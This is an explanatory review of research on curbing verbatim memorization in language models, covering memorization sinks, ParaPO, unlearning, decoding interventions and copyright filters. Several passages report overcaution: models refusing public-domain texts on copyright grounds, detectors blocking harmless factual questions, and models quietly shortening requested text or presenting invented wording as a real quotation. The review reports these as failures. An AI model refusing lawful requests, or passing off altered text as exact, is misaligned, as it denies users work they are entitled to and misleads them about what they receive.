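Memorization sinks let a model memorize text during training, but in a place the developer can find. To show why this might be necessary, Ghosal and colleagues trained one small model on 100 children's stories repeated 128 times and another on repeated strings of random tokens. They then used two methods to find and switch off the neurons (small units that respond to particular patterns) responsible for the memorization in each trained model. Removing the stories damaged the model's general ability more than removing the random strings. A memorized story shares grammar and vocabulary with other stories, so the model apparently stores it in the same neurons it uses for ordinary writing. The researchers also proved,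 for a simplified network, that ordinary training favours sharing neurons in this way.

Ghosal and colleagues tried to confine memorization to one group of neurons by letting repeated texts change only that group and all other texts change only the remaining, general neurons. This failed in two ways. The general neurons learned less because the repeated texts never changed them. They also came to rely on the memorizing neurons during training, so the model got worse when the researchers deleted those.

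The version that worked has these steps:

1. The developer sets aside some neurons in each layer as sinks. In the first experiments, 30% were sinks and the other 70% were shared.
2. Every text gets a label. The shared neurons are active for all texts, but each label switches on only a fixed selection of the sinks, the same ones each time the text recurs.
3. After training, the developer deletes all the sinks.

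Other texts keep overwriting a story's exact wording in the shared neurons between its repeats. The story's sinks keep the wording because they are inactive most of the time. The model can then predict the story well with its sinks on, which leaves less pressure on the shared neurons to store it too. Since the shared neurons work with a different selection of sinks for each text, they don't come to depend on any of the sinks.

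The researchers tested the method on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens of web text and some repeated stories. After ordinary training, the models predicted the repeated stories much better than new ones. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of this gap, and the models still predicted new stories about as well as, or better than, models trained on deduplicated data, so they kept much of the benefit of repetition.

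The method closed half the gap, which is a partial success. The researchers measured how well the models predicted the stories but did not test whether an attacker could still extract them. The training runs were also tiny compared with commercial ones. In a separate test of several model sizes, smaller models lost more general ability, which suggests that the method may work better in larger models.

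The most practical obstacle is labeling the data. Every copy of a text has to activate the same sinks, so the developer must recognize the copies before training starts. The method still worked when 10% of the repeats had the wrong label, but it was much less effective at 50%. Recognizing copies is also the difficult part of deduplication, for example when a news article has a different headline on every site.

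### Comparing the four methods

The table combines the results with what the mechanisms imply where tests are lacking.

| | Quotations | Facts | Personal data | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deduplication** | Less recall of copied pages, but famous passages survive | Little loss likely, since one copy remains | No help if the detail appears once or in many wordings | Little loss, but no benefit from repeating good text |
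| **Differential privacy** | Very little recall | Large loss, worst for rare facts | A proven limit, which weakens with each repeat | Large loss, and much more computation |
| **Goldfish loss** | Very little recall, except of some famous works | Content survives; rare facts largely untested | Short details probably survive | Little loss found, with 2% to 33% more text to read |
| **Memorization sinks** | Weaker memory of repeated text; extraction untested | Untested; facts found in one text may go with the sinks | Untested | Little loss in small models |

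For a developer worried mainly about copyright, goldfish loss looks like the best tradeoff, preferably after deduplication. Only differential privacy offers real protection for a phone number that appears once, but its drawbacks are so large that few developers of general chatbots would use it. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records might, because the protection would apply only to the further training. Ramesh and colleagues found that further training with differential privacy did not noticeably disturb what GPT-J already knew.

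None of these studies compares all four methods on the same model and data, so the differences in the table could partly reflect model size or the choice of test. The most important missing measurement is probably the effect of goldfish loss on rare facts in a large, capable model. The researchers also counted every recited passage as a failure, so nobody measured how well the models could still recite a statute or a poem on request.

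Hans and colleagues suggest applying goldfish loss only to documents from high-risk sources. A developer could then train on public-domain poems and statutes with the standard loss, so the model could still learn to recite them exactly. But the developer would have to sort trillions of tokens by source before training, and a chapter of a novel pasted into a forum would probably end up in the low-risk group.

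## Whether a trained model can learn when to recite

A developer can let a model memorize texts during pretraining, without sorting them first, and then use post-training to teach it when to recite them. Ideally, the model would recite the Gettysburg Address on request but would not copy a page of a novel into a short story. Researchers can judge such training only if they measure both wanted quotation and unwanted copying, as Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) did in *ParaPO*.

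### Pairs of memorized text and paraphrase

ParaPO, short for Paraphrase Preference Optimization, trains a model to prefer a reworded version of a passage to the version it has memorized.

1. The researchers took a million random web documents from the Pile. They gave the model the first 64 tokens of each and compared its next 32 tokens with the original.
2. They kept the 16,000 passages that the model reproduced most closely.
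3. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, rewrote each passage in different words with the same meaning.
4. They trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimization, a common post-training method that learns from a better and a worse response.

The penalty for each pair is:

L = −log σ(β × [log(P(y)/P₀(y)) − log(P(x)/P₀(x))])

Here x is the memorized passage and y is the paraphrase. P is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a text, and P₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to it. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly changes in probability affect the penalty.

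At the start of training, P and P₀ are equal, so the penalty is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the memorized passage 1,000 times less probable without changing the paraphrase's probability. The penalty then falls to about 0.41. Because the passage is 96 tokens long, making each token about 7% less probable is enough for a 1,000-fold reduction.

### Fewer copies and almost no quotations

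Chen and colleagues tested copying from web pages and books by giving the model the start of a passage and counting the passage as copied if more than half of the continuation matched in the right order. They also asked for stories, poems and speeches, and measured how many 11-grams (runs of eleven consecutive words or word pieces) in the output also occurred in the Pile. They tested quotation by asking for famous poems and the openings of public-domain books by title. The model got credit if more than half of the first 50 words matched in order, so a recitation with a third of its words wrong could still pass.

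The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, before any post-training as a chatbot.

| Further training | Web passages copied | Book passages copied | 11-grams copied in creative writing | Texts quoted on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 15.6% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| Ordinary training on the paraphrases | 31.9% | 11.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| ParaPO with random passages | 24.4% | 12.6% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
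| ParaPO with memorized passages | 21.6% | 1.6% | 12.9% | 1.5% |

ParaPO cut book copying by 90%, but it also cut quotation by 94%. Copying in creative writing, the clearest case of regurgitation here, fell by only a quarter. The model had therefore learned to avoid memorized wording in general without learning to tell a request for a poem from an accidental copy. That isn't surprising, since every training pair favoured the paraphrase and none included a request for a quotation. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning also fell by about 3 to 5 points.

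The loss was smaller in Qwen2.5 7B, where quotation fell from 31.0% to 12.5%. But ParaPO also reduced web copying less there, from 35.3% to 29.5%.

### A switch for copying

The researchers then tried to make the behaviour depend on a system prompt, an instruction that a developer places before the conversation. They attached "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No" to each pair at random. The paraphrase remained the preferred text in pairs marked "No", but they reversed the pairs marked "Yes", so the model learned to prefer the memorized wording there. They also mixed in ordinary preference data to protect the model's other abilities.

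They tested this on Tulu 3 8B, an open chatbot whose developers started from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Version of Tulu 3 8B | Web passages copied | Book passages copied | 11-grams copied in creative writing | Texts quoted on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9% | 1.2% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Original, with an instruction not to copy | 16.0% | 1.0% | 8.4% | 17.3% |
| ParaPO without a switch | 15.7% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
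| ParaPO with the switch at "Yes" | 16.1% | 0.4% | 8.6% | 27.5% |
| ParaPO with the switch at "No" | 7.6% | 0.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |

The model quoted almost as well as before with the switch at "Yes", and it copied less than half as much web text as the original did when the switch was at "No". Without the training, the instruction had much less effect on web copying, so the training made the model better at following it. But the "No" setting also made the answers worse. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison of answer quality, the model scored 23.9 at "No" and 34.8 at "Yes", while the original scored 32.8.

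The results provide little evidence about novels, because the original chatbot already copied only 1.2% of the book passages. Ordinary post-training had reduced that figure from about 16% and slightly improved quotation. The drop in copying may be partly due to format, since a chatbot tends to respond to a pasted passage instead of continuing it.

In creative writing, ParaPO mostly made copied passages shorter. Without a switch, it lowered the share of copied 11-grams in Tulu's stories from 7.5% to 3.8%, but the share of copied 5-grams fell only from 97.4% to 97.0%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learns to depart from a memorized passage after writing part of it. That would help a novelist who wants original prose, but it would not protect a phone number, because a phone number is only a few tokens long.

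Preference training can also badly damage a model's answers to factual questions. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) used five public-domain novels as a stand-in for copyrighted books and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them until it had memorized much of the text. They then trained it to prefer a refusal to a copied passage and a factual answer to a refusal. The share of each test passage that it copied fell from 26.3% to 0.2%, but 58% of its answers to factual questions about the novels got stuck in repetition, compared with 8% before. With Mistral 7B, the same training left repetition at 10% to 14%, close to where it started, but reduced copying less, from 14.1% to 5.5% in the main run.

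### Allowing one text and not another

ParaPO's switch lets a developer control recitation, but it does not teach the model when to recite. A developer could set it to "No" for a story-writing tool and "Yes" for a poetry archive. But a general chatbot may get requests for the Gettysburg Address and a chapter of a novel in the same conversation, and neither setting suits both. The researchers assigned the settings at random, so the training did not link permission to the kind of text. A developer could instead train with "Yes" only on public-domain works, though that would require the same sorting of texts that makes selective pretraining difficult.

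Older evidence suggests that a model can learn to make this distinction fairly well for famous works. In *SHIELD*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked models for the opening of copyrighted bestsellers and for the lyrics of popular songs. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 98% of requests for books and all requests for lyrics. In similar tests on public-domain texts, it refused only 1.5% of prompts for poems and 2% of those for books.

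When a prompt contained only the first 50 words of a copyrighted book, without the title, GPT-4o never refused, and it sometimes copied a long run of text. For books that are in copyright in some countries but not in others, the right response depends on the user's location. GPT-4o refused 80% of direct requests for these books.

Newer systems still make poor choices about copyright in a related task. In *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026), AI agents designed websites, merchandise and pitch decks using content from a set of copyrighted and public-domain works. The agents chose copyrighted works although public-domain ones were available. Open-weight models did so more often under time pressure or when the user expressed certain preferences. The agents selected content they had found rather than reciting it from memory, but a model that recites would have to make the same judgement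 about copyright.

### Unlearning chosen texts

Unlearning starts with a list of texts to forget. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make those texts less probable. A newer method, negative preference optimization, does this more gently to avoid damaging the model. Chen and colleagues applied both methods to the books from their copying test.

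Book copying by Llama 3.1 8B fell from 15.6% to 0.4% with gradient ascent and to zero with the newer method. Web copying fell only from 33.4% to about 28%, and copying in creative writing hardly changed. Unlearning should work roughly this way, since the web passages weren't on the list of texts to unlearn. The method is therefore a reasonable candidate for removing a particular text or phone number that someone reports, but a poor way to stop regurgitation in general.

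Even a precise list did not fully protect wanted text. Both unlearning methods lowered Llama's quotation score from 26.5% to 17.0%, a loss of more than a third, though Qwen's fell only from 31.0% to 30.5%. Unlearning still preserved far more of Llama's quotation than ParaPO did.

Drawing up the list is also hard. In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) point out that wanted memorization, such as facts and quotations, is difficult to separate from the unwanted kind in real text. They avoided the problem by inserting artificial errors and trigger phrases into the training data of small models, then compared 17 ways to suppress them. Penalties during training were slow and mostly ineffective. Retraining on corrected data worked but took a lot of computation. Their own method, BalancedSubnet, which Merullo and colleagues later compared with the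 curvature edit, gave the best balance between removing memorization and preserving performance. In a small language model, it removed all the inserted errors with almost no loss in predicting ordinary text.

These experiments show that a developer can suppress recitation of a known list of passages in small models with modest downsides. They don't show how to choose the list, and BalancedSubnet did not work reliably in larger models. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) later reported that it cut recitation from 52.9% to 5.9% in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, but only from 89.3% to 86.7% in one with 6.9 billion.

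### Intervening while the model writes

Zhang, Shang and Li propose a method that leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal calculations as it generates text. To set it up, they compare the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the text in question. For each token, they calculate:

signal = log P(token from the model) − log P(token from the reference)

In the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models give the word "is" a high probability, so the signal there is close to zero. If the model gives the next correct digit a probability of 90% and the reference gives it 10%, the signal is log 9, or about 2.2. In the researchers' tests, the 10% of tokens with the strongest signal accounted for 30% to 89% of the total positive signal, which suggests that correcting the model at relatively few tokens might be enough.

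From the tokens with a positive signal, they calculate a direction *u* for detecting recall and a direction *v* for weakening it. The reference model is then no longer needed. As the model writes, a program checks its internal state *h*, a long list of numbers, and makes this change only when the size of u·h exceeds a threshold:

h′ = h − β × (u·h) × v

The product u·h measures how far the state points in the detection direction, and β sets the strength of the correction. The program does nothing at most points.

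In the larger Pythia model, this reduced recitation from 89.3% to 7.0% of the test passages. But perplexity rose by half, from 19.5 to 29.2, which is a large increase for a method designed to intervene only where needed.

Results on personal records were more mixed. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B further on records that appeared three or eight times. For records with three copies, the method reduced full reproduction from 77% to 1%, but the model's score on the usefulness test fell from 0.61 to 0.22. The model still reproduced 84% of the records with eight copies. A more cautious version, which acts only after two suspicious tokens in a row, did less damage but had no effect on the records with eight copies.

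The signal reflects how much the model has learned from a text, not whether anyone wants the text recited. The words of the Gettysburg Address could trigger it as easily as Alice's number. Zhang, Shang and Li acknowledge that a strong signal at a single token can come from legitimate learning, and in their main tests they count every recited passage as a failure.

Other methods use a second model throughout. Alshehyari and colleagues tested one in which a small model trained on the protected novels predicts each next token, and a program subtracts its scores from the main model's. This lowered the copied share only from 26.3% to about 19% or 20%, because a safeguard against nonsense limits how far the program can shift the output away from the main model's most likely words. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses a safer model as its reference and limits the risk in each output. The developer can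 adjust this limit without retraining. If the safer model had been trained on public-domain works, such a method might leave famous old quotations mostly intact, since both models could predict them.

### Refusals, filters and copyright checks

A developer can also stop a recitation before it starts or before the user sees it. The simplest control is a refusal, which may come from the model's own training or from a separate detector. An output filter compares the answer with a collection of protected texts and blocks matches. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty answer with the stop reason "RECITATION" and the title of the matching book. They infer that Google keeps copies of these books for comparison.

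Some filters try to avoid possible infringement by changing the wording instead of blocking the answer, which can produce a false quotation when the user has asked for a real one. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested MemFree, which steers the model away from exact matches while it writes. Asked for the first 100 words of the first Harry Potter novel, Llama 3 still presented its output as the requested text. The output began correctly, but the rest was made up, including a description of Mrs Dursley with a bird's-nest hairdo.

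*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes BloomScrub, which aims to remove text quoted verbatim from a protected collection while keeping the information. This works for someone who wants a summary of a novel, but a critic who needs two exact sentences would lose them.

Liu, Sun and colleagues propose checking copyright status. A detector looks for text from known works in the prompt or the answer, and a program then searches the web to find out whether the work is still in copyright. If it is, the program uses examples to instruct the model to refuse verbatim copies but answer other questions about the work. With this check, the refusal rate for copyrighted books rose from 49% to 100% for GPT-4o and from 5% to 95% for Llama 3, across both kinds of prompts tested. The researchers report no extra refusals for public-domain texts. Because a program looks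 up the status, the model does not need retraining when a copyright expires. But the check covers only works the detector can recognize, and the instruction to refuse verbatim copies makes no obvious allowance for a short lawful quotation.

### Lawful text that these controls block

The clearest measurements of over-blocking come from 2024, when Liu, Sun and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of their prompts for public-domain poems and 75% of those for public-domain books. In one example, a Claude 3 model declined to give the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, citing copyright, although Dickens published the novel in 1859. Anthropic has replaced these models several times since, so the figures are not a guide to Claude today. GPT-4o's very low refusal rates in the same tests show that developers could already avoid most of this over-blocking.

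A detector can also block facts. Alshehyari and colleagues trained one to recognize, from the model's internal state, when a prompt was likely to lead to copying. It reduced the copied share from 26.3% to 2.9%, but it also blocked 16% of simple factual questions, such as who Jonathan Harker is in *Dracula*, and 84% of questions that asked the model to describe an event in one of the novels. The researchers wanted to prevent close retellings of the plot, but only 5% of the unprotected model's answers to the event questions were similar enough to the original to count as suspect. Most of the blocked answers would probably have been harmless. The detector had learned to recognize the books as a topic rather than attempts to copy them.

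Some refusals to repeat text have nothing to do with memory. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, put Wikipedia text in the prompt and asked models to repeat it. In mid-2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Some refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy its text with credit. Copyright was probably a minor cause, since about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited length. The models also sometimes agreed to repeat a text and then shortened it. A reader who takes the shortened text for an exact quotation may be worse off than one who gets a refusal.

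These tests use public-domain or freely licensed texts, which a model can lawfully recite in full. They don't measure how often a model refuses a reviewer who wants two sentences of a new novel. A general duty to respect creators' rights, such as the one in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, doesn't specify how much of the novel the model may quote. A developer would need a more specific rule about length, purpose and the kind of work. It could then train the model to reason through that rule, as OpenAI does with its safety rules in deliberative alignment.

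### Text that remains in the weights

Critics object that post-training methods hide memorized text without removing it. ParaPO gives good evidence for this, because the model quotes 27.5% of the test texts under one instruction and 10.5% under the other, with the same weights. The weights must still contain the wording for the model to recite it when the instruction changes.

Ordinary post-training seems to hide text in the same way. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues measured how much of several copyrighted books two versions of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced, counting only words in matching runs of five or more. The version without post-training reproduced up to 92% of a book, while the chatbot version reproduced about 10% to 25%. They also found that later fine-tuning can restore recall that a developer has suppressed.

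Their coverage figures need careful interpretation. In tests that crossed from one author to others, about three quarters of the matched words lay in runs of only five to nine words. Many runs this short are ordinary phrases or small fragments, and a book covered by them is far from a readable copy. Only 5.6% of the matched words lay in runs of 50 or more, but the longest runs exceeded 460 words, which is too long to explain by chance.

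How much this matters depends on who has the weights and, in copyright cases, on whether a court looks at the weights or the outputs. Once a company publishes the weights, it can no longer limit further training, so using the system prompt to control recitation offers little protection against someone determined to extract the text.

Defenders of these methods can reply that a model without a search tool can quote only what it has memorized. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, used almost the same training as ParaPO for the opposite purpose. They had a model write several answers to each question, scored each answer by how much of its wording also appeared in Wikipedia, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answers. In Llama 2 7B's answers, the share of 25-character strings that matched Wikipedia rose from 34.9% to 54.5% on real search questions and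 from 26.8% to 41.4% on questions from a different source. Standard measures of answer quality stayed about the same or improved slightly.

In one example, the original model said that LeBron James had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards. After the training, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and said, in Wikipedia's wording, that he had won six, all without a search. Still, this is closer to reliable borrowing than to quotation, because a 25-character match is only a few words long and the model doesn't mark which words it copied.

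The developer chooses which collection the model learns to quote, and Zhang, Marone and colleagues stress that it should contain accurate, low-risk text. A developer could combine the two methods by rewarding exact wording from approved sources and paraphrases of everything else, though neither paper tests this. The argument for keeping John Smith's phone number in the weights is much weaker, because a stranger has no legitimate need to quote it.
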